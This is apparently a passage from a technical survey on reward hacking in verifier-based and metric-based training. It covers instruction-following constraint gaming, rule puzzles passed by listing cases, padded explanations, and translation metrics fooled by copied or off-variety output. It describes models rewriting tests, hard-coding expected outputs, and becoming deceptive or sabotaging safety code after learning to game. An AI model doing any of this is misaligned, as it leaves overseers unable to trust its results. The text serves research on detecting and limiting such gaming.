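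### Adding a second judgement to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore answer quality by adding a reward model. If $V$ is the reward from the constraint checks and $S$ is the reward model's score for the response, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

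The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. The reward model's score counts only for responses that have earned some credit from the checks.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 |
| Constraint checks and reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6 |

The gate recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but the model lost about three-quarters of its improvement on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe constraint scores as only slightly lower. Part of the difference could come from the length of training, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and theirs typically took about 2,000.

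The gate also leaves some incentive to write empty answers. Suppose $V$ is 1 for a response that meets the constraint and 0 for one that doesn't. A good answer that meets it earns 2, a list of keywords that meets it earns 0.5, and a good answer that narrowly misses it earns 0. On a prompt where the model never writes a good answer that meets the constraint, training still favours the list of keywords.

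*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed that incentive by rewarding a response only if it passes every constraint check and a language model judges that it does what the user wanted, so an empty answer earns the same as any other failure.

Trap prompts, which played no part in the reward, measured how often the model gamed the check. One asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets, and a response that puts only the word "title" between the brackets counts as gaming. Others catch lists of dummy entries and a single letter repeated to reach a word count. The added judgement reduced gaming from 14.53% to 7.60% of trap prompts.

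A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 79.48% to 87.43% on IFEval, while its average score on twelve general benchmarks barely changed. But about half of the measured gaming remained, and fixed patterns can detect only the kinds of gaming that someone has thought of.

### The same problem in newer models

The trade-off between constraints and content persists in stronger models. Yoon and colleagues had three AI judges rate frontier models' answers to IFBench requests with and without their constraints. Every model answered well without the constraints, but when they were included, the models that satisfied the most constraints tended to give the worst answers. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10 without the constraint. When it also had to include exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00.

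These comparisons can't show that training on checks was the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. The released versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, provide stronger evidence. In all three available pairs, the version after RLVR satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers than the version before it, although RLVR also covered other tasks.

Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and the constraint checks that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

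On prompts where a model went from failing the check to passing it, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed from the start. The models had learned to answer less fully in general. The difficulty of obeying a constraint can't explain the second drop, because the models already obeyed it on those prompts. The decline was steepest for constraints on individual words, where responses also became much shorter.

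### Why rewarding likelihood alone fails

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF, which needs neither a reward model nor a judge. It starts from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ the response, then

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every response. The first term on the right is high when the response satisfies the constraint, which is what the verifier measures. The middle term, which the verifier does not measure, is the probability of the response if the user had made the request without any constraint. "Config" satisfies the constraint but would be a very unlikely answer to a plain request for an explanation.

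The reference model can supply this missing term by computing $\ell$, the average log-probability per token of each response given the request alone. Training on constraint checks lowered the average $\ell$ of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding a high $\ell$ as well as passing the check. This raised $\ell$ to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with the checks alone. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and became very repetitive.

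Repetition raises a response's average log-probability because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Suppose an 80-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5. If the model adds 320 tokens of repetition with an average of −0.1, the average for the whole response rises to −0.38. This is how the model raised the likelihood metric without improving its answers.

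CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a band. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt with the constraint and again without it. The reference model then scores both answers against the request alone. The answer written under the constraint sets the lower limit, $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained answer sets the upper limit, $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a response satisfies, its reward is

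$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \text{ or } v = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the band runs from −2.0 to −1.0 and three responses satisfy every constraint. A bare keyword with an $\ell$ of −5 gets a reward of 1, a normal answer at −1.5 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.4 gets 0. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, there is no bonus, and only responses above $\ell_1$ lose their reward.

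The bonus can matter even when it is small. Once every response in a GRPO group passes, only the bonus separates them, and the standard form of GRPO rescales rewards so that small differences count. That may be why bonuses anywhere from 0.001 to 1 preserved answer quality.

The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality (out of 10) | Average $\ell$ | Tokens per response |
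|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Band without a lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Band without an upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF (full band) | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The model went back to very short answers without the lower limit, and its answers became longer and somewhat worse without the upper limit. Only using both limits improved constraint satisfaction without reducing quality.

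### What the band costs

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59. That gain is less than half of what the checks alone achieved. The value of the extra gain from the checks alone is debatable, since many of the additional passes came from responses that barely answered the request.

Strengthening the KL penalty enough to preserve the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answer quality limited the gain in constraint satisfaction to less than one point, compared with 6.6 points for CALIF. The penalty discourages every kind of change, including those needed to obey constraints.

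Yoon and colleagues also replaced the band with a bonus for responses that a language model judged to be good. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, two models gave slightly better answers than with CALIF but satisfied slightly fewer constraints. The training judge used the same instructions as the final judge, which probably biased the comparison in favour of the bonus. CALIF needs less memory and compute than a separate judge, because it uses the reference model that ordinary training with a KL penalty already keeps in memory and needs at most one more pass over each response.

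Benchmarks with other kinds of requirements are the better test. Yoon and colleagues used three whose criteria also cover meaning and usefulness, and made 45 comparisons between trained models and their starting points. CALIF improved the score in 40 of them, while training on constraint checks alone improved it in only 14.

The band depends on the starting model already answering the plain request well. If its unconstrained answers are poor, the upper limit will discourage better answers that happen to be more predictable. Yoon and colleagues tested CALIF only with GRPO. For a fixed set of preference pairs, a developer could use the same calculation to drop pairs whose chosen response falls outside the band, but it is unknown whether this works as well.

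### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

Format constraints are added to a task, so it is easy to see what checking them misses. The gap is less obvious when the check appears to cover the whole task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

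Many different rules can be correct, so the usual verifier applies the model's rule to the trains and checks whether it gives the right labels. But a list of statements like "train 0 goes east" also gives the right labels, even though it only repeats the data and would be useless for a new train. Some models wrote such lists directly, and others made them look like a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1" and so on through all the eastbound trains.

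The researchers test for this by renaming every train and car, without changing their colours or other properties, and applying the same answer again. A real rule still works, but an answer that just lists names fails because those names no longer exist.

A range of models attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano produced 368 answers that passed the ordinary check but failed after renaming, compared with 4 for the full GPT-5. Most of these shortcuts came on the harder puzzles. GPT-5 mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest, so it used some of the extra computing time to find ways around the check.

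None of the models without RLVR produced shortcuts. This suggests that RLVR encourages them, but Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts, but a later version of the larger one, trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that renames the objects first. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score after renaming rose together for about 250 steps, then diverged until they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. With the renaming verifier, there was almost no gap.

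Renaming takes little effort and also suits preference pairs, because it can turn a false pass into a fail before training starts. But it catches only lists that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars, and that list would still pass after renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would be more likely to expose it.

### Right decisions, wrong reasons

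A check on the final answer also does not cover the reasons given for it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how much this matters using models that had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, which gives 124,416 possible requests. A program can go through all of them and compute exactly which features decided the outcome.

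Suppose a policy blocked a request because of two features. A faithful explanation cites those two, and a padded one cites all ten. Three ways of scoring them give different results:

| What the check rewards | Explanation citing the 2 real reasons | Explanation citing all 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| The right decision only | Full marks | Full marks |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | Full marks | Full marks |
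| Exact check, which also penalises irrelevant features | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The padded explanation's score of 0.33 combines recall and precision. Its recall is 1 because it includes both real reasons, and its precision is 0.2 because only two of the ten features it cites matter.

Before training any model, the researchers measured how often each check would score the worse of two explanations higher, counting each tie as half an error. The decision-only check had an error rate of 0.504, about the same as tossing a coin, so it would give a developer building preference pairs no information about which explanation was more faithful. The check for sufficient features had an error rate of 0.208.

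They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each check for 150 steps and scored the results with the exact check. The starting model scored 0.731. Training on the exact check raised the score to an average of 0.871 over two runs. With the decision-only check, nearly every response received full marks almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and the final score was 0.714.

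The check for sufficient features did more damage. In one run, the model's reward on new cases rose to 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. In the two runs with this check, the model went from citing 5–6 features per explanation to citing 7–9. A check that rewarded the model for including the real reasons but didn't penalise extra ones also led to padding.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, the check for sufficient features lowered the true score in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the score fell by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

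Partial checks were not always harmful. A check based on a slightly outdated policy still ranked most explanations correctly, and models trained on it did about as well as models trained on the exact check. A model trained with an AI judge also did about as well, though only one run used it. The most important factors were whether a check ranked explanations correctly and whether its mistakes favoured something the model could easily do more of. For checks that reward completeness, the remedy is to add a penalty for irrelevant material.

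Padding can also go undetected by a held-out metric. When the researchers tested the models on real access policies, the one that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything barely lowered the score on those policies. Only the separate precision score showed the problem.

### Whether learned gaming spreads

A model that learns to game one check might also game others, or behave badly in ways unrelated to the check. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a number game. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 to make 22. It receives one file for the solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

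Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. In an extra stage before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the others to imitate 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Because they had kept every solution that passed the test, about 1.2% of the solutions, or fewer than 200, were cheats. Several models that had not cheated before then learned to cheat within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

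The habit carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed three models a few tests for each problem in the public HumanEval set, then measured the share of passing solutions that copied the expected outputs or returned a fixed value. For a Qwen model specialised in code, that share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it, and for the general Qwen model of the same size, it rose from 3% to 38%.

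The general model had learned to cheat in the number game by rewriting tests, but here it wrote the expected outputs into its programs. This suggests the models had learned something broader than a single trick. An AI monitor judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Both tasks involve code, and Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether gaming spreads further. They cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that suggests it can. In that work, Claude models that had learned to game coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage code for safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a narrower effect in an OpenAI model from the o3-mini family. As the model learned to game unit tests, it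 became more deceptive about its tool use, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

The models in these studies tampered with tests or exploited them in code. The results don't show that a model which learns to answer in bare keywords will also become deceptive, but they give developers a reason to take gaming seriously even when the task is unimportant.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed those few cheating examples before the imitation stage, the Qwen model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried. Preference pairs carry a similar risk, because a developer who selects chosen responses only by whether they pass the check will include any that passed by cheating.

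Good examples can also counteract a faulty check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same number game and added a reward learned from human demonstrations to the reward from the test. The model cheated very little and solved almost as many puzzles as one rewarded for truly correct answers, even though 10% of the demonstrations were cheats.

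## When the metric is itself a learned model: machine translation

A sentence can have many good translations, so an answer matcher can't mark a translation right or wrong. Translation researchers have instead used learned metrics such as COMET to choose training data and outputs. They have also kept asking people whether the chosen translations were better, so translation has the longest record of what happens when developers optimise a learned metric.

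### How COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX work

These metrics learn from translations that people have rated. Some raters gave each translation an overall score. Others used a protocol called MQM (multidimensional quality metrics), in which an expert marks every error and its severity, and the score is a weighted count of the errors.

COMET scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence and a human reference translation. A multilingual language model turns each of the three texts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. COMET then compares the translation's list with the other two, and a small network converts the result into a score.

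CometKiwi and the older COMET-QE are quality estimation metrics, meaning they need only the source and the translation. MetricX, from Google, works with or without a reference. It joins the texts into one input and predicts an MQM-style score, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a very bad one. Researchers often negate the score so that higher is better.

A developer can build preference pairs from these scores, as from any graded score, by pairing a high-scoring translation with a low-scoring one. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-$n$ selection on its translations, which translation researchers call reranking.

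COMET can choose between candidates even when there is no human reference, through a method called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Each candidate $y$ gets its average score with the model's other translations $y_1, \dots, y_M$ standing in as references:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u(y_j, y)$$

Here $u(y_j, y)$ is the metric's score for $y$ when $y_j$ is the reference. Suppose candidates A and B score 0.9 against each other, A and C score 0.5, and B and C score 0.6. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.55 for C, so the method returns B.

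Most of the evidence from human evaluation concerns reranking and MBR, but it is also relevant to preference pairs because developers often use these methods to select the preferred response.

### Better COMET scores, worse translations

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) generated up to 200 candidate translations for each sentence and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. They also tried tuned reranking, which scores each candidate by a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the translation model's log-probability. They chose the weights that gave the best COMET scores on separate sentences that had references.

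People then rated the translations from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the COMET score first and the human rating second:

| Test set | Ordinary translation | Reranked by COMET-QE | Tuned reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 0.580, 4.28 | 0.601, 4.19 | 0.628, 4.33 |
| English–Russian, large model | 0.536, 3.62 | 0.621, 3.25 | 0.644, 3.65 |
| English–German, small model | 0.303, 3.68 | 0.407, 3.67 | 0.472, 3.90 |
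| English–French, small model | 0.481, 3.92 | 0.555, 3.63 | 0.639, 4.05 |

Reranking by COMET-QE raised the COMET score on all four test sets. Human ratings fell by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on two of them and changed little on the others. Experts found 80 critical errors in the large models' Russian translations after reranking by COMET-QE, compared with 49 before.

COMET and COMET-QE made similar mistakes, which is unsurprising because they are similar models. But BLEURT, a learned metric from a different research group, also scored the translations chosen with COMET-QE above the ordinary translations on all four sets.

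BLEU did better here. Of the five methods that people rated, reranking by COMET-QE had both the lowest BLEU score and the lowest human rating on every set. But BLEU was less useful for judging tuned reranking, because it fell for both large models while people rated the translations slightly higher.

Tuned reranking also optimised for COMET score, yet it improved the translations. This is probably because a candidate had to score well on several metrics and be fairly likely under the translation model. An error in one metric was therefore less likely to determine which candidate was chosen.

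### Universal translations

Reranking can only pick from what the model already produces, whereas training can make a rare kind of output common. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Yan and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to raise their BLEURT scores. The models learned to produce absurd text that scored highly, including universal translations, sentences that score well whatever the source sentence says.

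If one such sentence scores 0.80 against every reference, and the model's real translations average 0.75, training favours producing that sentence every time. It works on every prompt, like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments. BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference, not the source. The result does not show that COMET has the same fault.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

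The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. The organisers first rank the systems with automatic metrics, then have people judge a selection of them.

In 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but in the human ranking it was among the winners for only eight (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For English to Spanish, four other systems had higher human scores. Unbabel-Tower70B still had more wins than any other participant's system, but the automatic ranking exaggerated its lead.

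Unbabel-Tower70B used COMET in MBR decoding. The organisers ranked systems with CometKiwi-XL and MetricX-23-XL rather than that version of COMET, and chose metrics built on different language models to limit bias. But the system's combined rank was 1.0 for every language pair, which is possible only if both metrics ranked it first or very nearly first, so adding the second metric did not correct any bias in the first.

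In 2025, the organisers combined five scores for most language pairs. Three came from CometKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL (a newer COMET model) and MetricX-24. The other two came from language models using GEMBA, a standard prompt for judging translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair.

People preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs they judged. For English to Japanese, six systems had higher human scores than Shy-hunyuan-MT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible reason. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it with GRPO on scores from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one of the ranking metrics, and from GEMBA with a different language model.

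That training evidently didn't ruin the system. Among the smaller, openly released systems, it was the best or joint best for ten language pairs.

The largest gap between metrics and people was for English to Egyptian Arabic. Higher is better in every column, and the human score is out of 100:

| System | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX-24 | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
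| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | −7.8 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | −8.5 | 0.238 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety. Quality estimation metrics usually get no information about the target language. The judging prompt did name it, and GPT-4.1 put these three systems in roughly the right order, but it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100. GPT-4.1 was also one of the systems it judged.

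Training on metrics probably wasn't the main cause in this case, since the human raters also gave some general-purpose language models scores below 5. The three learned metrics did not measure whether the translation was in the right variety of Arabic. A developer who used them to label preference pairs could have taught a model to avoid Egyptian Arabic.

### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. The interference is direct when the metric is used to pick the final translation, and indirect when it is used in training, for example to choose preference pairs. They expect direct interference to distort scores more, but they tested only MBR decoding and the filtering of training data.

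In the filtering experiment, each 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 80,000 translations chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by their score on CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX. For English to Chinese, the model with the highest score on each metric was the one trained on translations chosen by that metric.

Most of the other metrics also rose. BLEU, for example, increased from 21.7 to 26.2 when CometKiwi was used to select the data. Filtering therefore seems to have produced better models, but the scores were not enough to determine which of the three metrics was best for selecting data.

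MBR decoding gave more troubling results. With COMET as the metric, it raised a 7-billion-parameter translation model's English-to-Chinese COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered the BLEU score from 44.5 to 40.2.

To see what a normal improvement looks like, Pombal and colleagues compared this model with a 70-billion-parameter version using COMET and chrF, which counts matching runs of characters. The two metrics moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. With MBR decoding, the share was about 63%, and on roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. COMET scores were similarly inflated relative to human ratings from WMT24.

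Researchers often address interference by evaluating with a different metric. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the Unbabel system from WMT24 by measuring how well each metric ranked it against the other systems. On their scale, a score of 1 means that the metric's results completely match the human raters' judgements of which system is better and how certain the difference is.

| Metric | Against all systems | Against the strongest systems |
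|---|---|---|
| COMET (used by the system) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Switching to another learned metric was no better than using COMET, and chrF was much worse. An overlap metric can reveal a problem, as BLEU did in 2022, but it's a poor way to rank good systems.

Their proposed remedy, MintAdjust, estimates what the COMET score would have been without the interference:

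1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET.
2. Train a simple statistical model to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on the other metrics.
3. Use the predicted score, not the real one, for the system that did use COMET.

The basic version barely changed agreement when comparing all systems, and raised it from 0.678 to 0.685 for the strongest ones. Using only reference-based metrics as inputs raised agreement for all systems to between 0.851 and 0.866. The gains are modest, and the researchers found the better combination by trying several on the same human ratings.

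### When metric-chosen pairs helped

Preference pairs chosen by a metric can still improve translation. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual model with a variant of DPO, using a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. The translations improved on both automatic metrics and human evaluation. The model also improved in languages that were not used in the preference training.

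In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024), professional linguists rated translations from several strong systems, and the researchers measured how well different metrics reproduced those judgements. They then used metrics to label a dataset of about 18,000 examples in 18 language directions. Training on this dataset improved Tower, the family of translation models that includes Unbabel-Tower70B, on two public benchmarks.

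*CRPO* (2025) selects pairs by combining the metric's scores with the model's confidence, to find pairs from which the model can still learn. It reports better translations than other selection methods, but it does not correct the metric's mistakes.

The first two studies used human judgement to check the result or the metric, so their gains are more convincing than a higher score on the selection metric alone. However, Pombal and colleagues cite a 2024 study of another preference method, by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, in which metrics again overestimated the improvement.

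The number of candidates may also matter because, as in Wahi's example with five responses, a larger set is more likely to include a rare output that the metric badly overrates. Building pairs from a few candidates therefore gives these rare errors less influence than reranking 200 does.

### Holes in MetricX

Reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances to find such mistakes. In *Mending the Holes* (March 2026), Liu, Ouyang and colleagues used MetricX without reference translations as the reward. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few existing translations, so they trained only on untranslated sentences.

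In one example, the model had to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. Its own translation scored −2.91, although it repeated the whole text. A Korean translation scored −2.36, and a Chinese one with an invented remark about athletes concentrating on their training scored −2.05. XCOMET scored the translation with the invented remark lower than the model's own, but scored the Korean one highest of the three.

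Training made these faults worse. For some languages, the model ended up repeating the source sentence, which MetricX can score as perfect. Not all quality estimation metrics have this flaw. When the WMT25 organisers tested CometKiwi-XL on copied source text, the copies scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for human translations.

Liu and colleagues add two checks to the reward. The first is word alignment, which uses a separate language model to match words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If $m$ is the number of source words, $n$ the number of words in the translation and $a$ the number of matched pairs, then precision is $a/n$ and recall is $a/m$. The alignment score combines them:

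$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Extra material lowers precision, and missing material lowers recall. Suppose both the source and a good translation have 20 words, and 18 match. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so $F$ is 0.9. If the model adds ten words that match nothing, precision falls to 0.6 and $F$ to 0.72.

A copy of the source would match almost perfectly, so the second check identifies the language of the translation. The full reward is

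$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \text{MetricX score} + 20F & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example with ten extra words, the penalty for padding is 3.6 points, far more than the 0.86 points by which the invented remark beat the model's own translation on MetricX. The researchers also had to remove passages in other languages before these calculations, because the language check alone often missed translations that mixed two languages.

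Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO. The one based on LLaMAX, a multilingual model, clearly outperformed the original LLaMAX across 1,414 language directions. Translation also improved in directions that were not in the training data.

Some of the evaluation measures were closely related to the reward, including the same MetricX model, this time with references, and the same program for detecting the wrong language. Liu and colleagues also used a version of BLEU, Gemini as a judge and human raters, which are better tests of whether the translations improved.

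The same reward could label fixed preference pairs. A simpler option would be to discard any translation that is in the wrong language or much longer than its source, before MetricX scores the rest.

### Relations that are easy to miss

Evaluation should use a metric unrelated to the one that selected the data or outputs. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX come from different research groups and use different model designs, but they are still related because they were trained on similar human ratings. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations.

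Even researchers who know about the problem find it hard to avoid evaluating with metrics related to the one they used for selection. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selected translations with CometKiwi and evaluated them with five other metrics, all of which use reference translations. One of them, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as CometKiwi. People also judged the English–Japanese translations, so those results have firmer support.

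A metric can also influence a system through data that someone else prepared. For WMT25, the organisers published a list of recommended training collections and added CometKiwi scores to most of them. A team that kept only the high-scoring examples would have been using CometKiwi to select data, even if it never ran the metric. The automatic ranking then used a larger CometKiwi model.

Language model judges don't solve this problem. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) explain that they used GEMBA, a language model judge, partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank with learned metrics. However, some participants had already used GEMBA as a reward.

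A metric can also influence the reference translations. For its 2026 task on automatic evaluation, WMT (2026) describes references that are machine translations, either corrected by people or selected and reviewed automatically. If a learned metric helps select a reference, a system optimised for that metric may produce translations closer to that reference, and even BLEU could then score that system higher.

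In 2025, WMT also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would judge, usually 18 per language pair. A system with inflated scores could therefore take the place of a better one. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously bad ones, and compare translations directly (WMT, 2026).

Direct comparison may also be a better way to select translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) used a round-robin vote between candidates. The vote's choices agreed with human judgements much more closely than those of standard reranking methods.

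## Detecting and limiting overoptimisation during training

Translation researchers compared their metric scores with human ratings of the output and found that the scores were inflated. A developer training on any task metric needs a similar independent measurement, and has to arrange it before training starts.

### What to prepare before training

The independent measurement should judge the whole response. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a more accurate checker can miss the problem if it applies the same criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts to mention, and a language model judged which criteria each response met.

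In one run the training judge was accurate. Three frontier models using the same rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so there was little penalty for mistakes or padding.

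Once a developer uses a score to pick a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), that score no longer counts as held out. The developer therefore needs two sets of prompts kept out of training: a monitoring set for scoring every checkpoint, and a final set for scoring only the one it keeps. If seven checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average.

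Small monitoring sets make overoptimisation harder to detect. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) used DPO to improve a classifier of polarising posts. On 160 development examples, its F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, averaged over both classes) rose from 0.738 to 0.789. On the 1,452 test examples, the same model scored 0.766, below the organisers' baseline of 0.780.

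The developer should also prepare variants of the check that never appear in training. For a format task, these can be other types of constraint. For a puzzle, they can be the same puzzle with its objects renamed, as in the test by Helff and colleagues. If the training score rises but the score on the variants doesn't, the model is learning the particulars of the training check.

### How many responses to read

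People can recognise kinds of gaming that nobody thought to test for, so part of the budget should go to having people read passing responses. If a share $r$ of these responses are gamed, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $r$ of roughly $3/n$. Finding no gamed responses in a sample of 300 therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

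| Passing responses read | Upper limit if none are gamed | If 1 is gamed | If 3 are gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

These limits assume one response per prompt and a reader who recognises every gamed response. If the reader notices only 80% of them, finding none in 300 responses gives a limit of about 1.2%.

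Comparing how often a trick appears in two checkpoints' responses takes far more reading than estimating an upper limit for one checkpoint. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, a developer would have to read about 770 responses from each. A sensible compromise is to read 50 responses from every checkpoint, which is enough to notice a common trick, and 300 from the one the developer intends to keep.

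### What to watch during training

The basic chart plots the training score and the monitoring score against training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) plots both scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, also trained with medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, the cheap training judge and a stronger judge from another company scored the same answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which was affordable for occasional tests but not for training.

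Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The size of the gap between two judges' scores means little, because one judge may be stricter. A fixed difference in strictness can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, so the developer should look for scores moving in opposite directions. Even this doesn't prove overoptimisation, since the stronger judge could be making new mistakes on the new kind of answer. Reading some of the responses helps the developer tell which is happening.

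Some other measurements take almost no extra work:

- **Length.** Record the median as well as the average, because a few very long responses can hide a general shortening.
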